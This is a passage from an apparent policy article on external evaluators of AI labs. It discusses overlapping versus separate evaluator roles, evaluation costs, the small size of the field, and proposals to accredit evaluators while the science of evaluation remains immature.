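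Having several evaluators makes it harder for one biased or careless team to mislead everyone. OpenAI's choice of four evaluators looks like a step in this direction, but it gave them largely different jobs. Transluce will study whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough, while Goodfire looks inside models during training, so Goodfire is unlikely to notice if Transluce makes a mistake. A real second opinion would require two teams to examine the same claim separately, which costs more. Chen and colleagues report that testing several agents on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, can cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. Separate teams could also make the same error if they used the same AI model to read their transcripts.

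There may also be too few evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, calls the field relatively new and says that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work but can't replace it. That view benefits the companies, but it is probably true for now, given that METR's whole team at Anthropic has six people.

Accreditation would let a public body exclude evaluators with bad methods or hidden conflicts, much as the proposed licences for verification organisations would. Evaluators have begun to write their own standard, AEF-1, and the AI Evaluator Forum reports early adoption. But accreditors need criteria for judging evaluators. Participants in CSET's workshop agreed that red teaming had no established best practices, and José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher who has worked on evaluation, told Transformer that the science of evaluation was "non-existent".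 Without agreed criteria, a licence might give a weak test undeserved authority. An accreditor could start with what it can already check, such as an evaluator's clients, funding and publication terms, and add an examination of technical skill once researchers agree on what a good test is.
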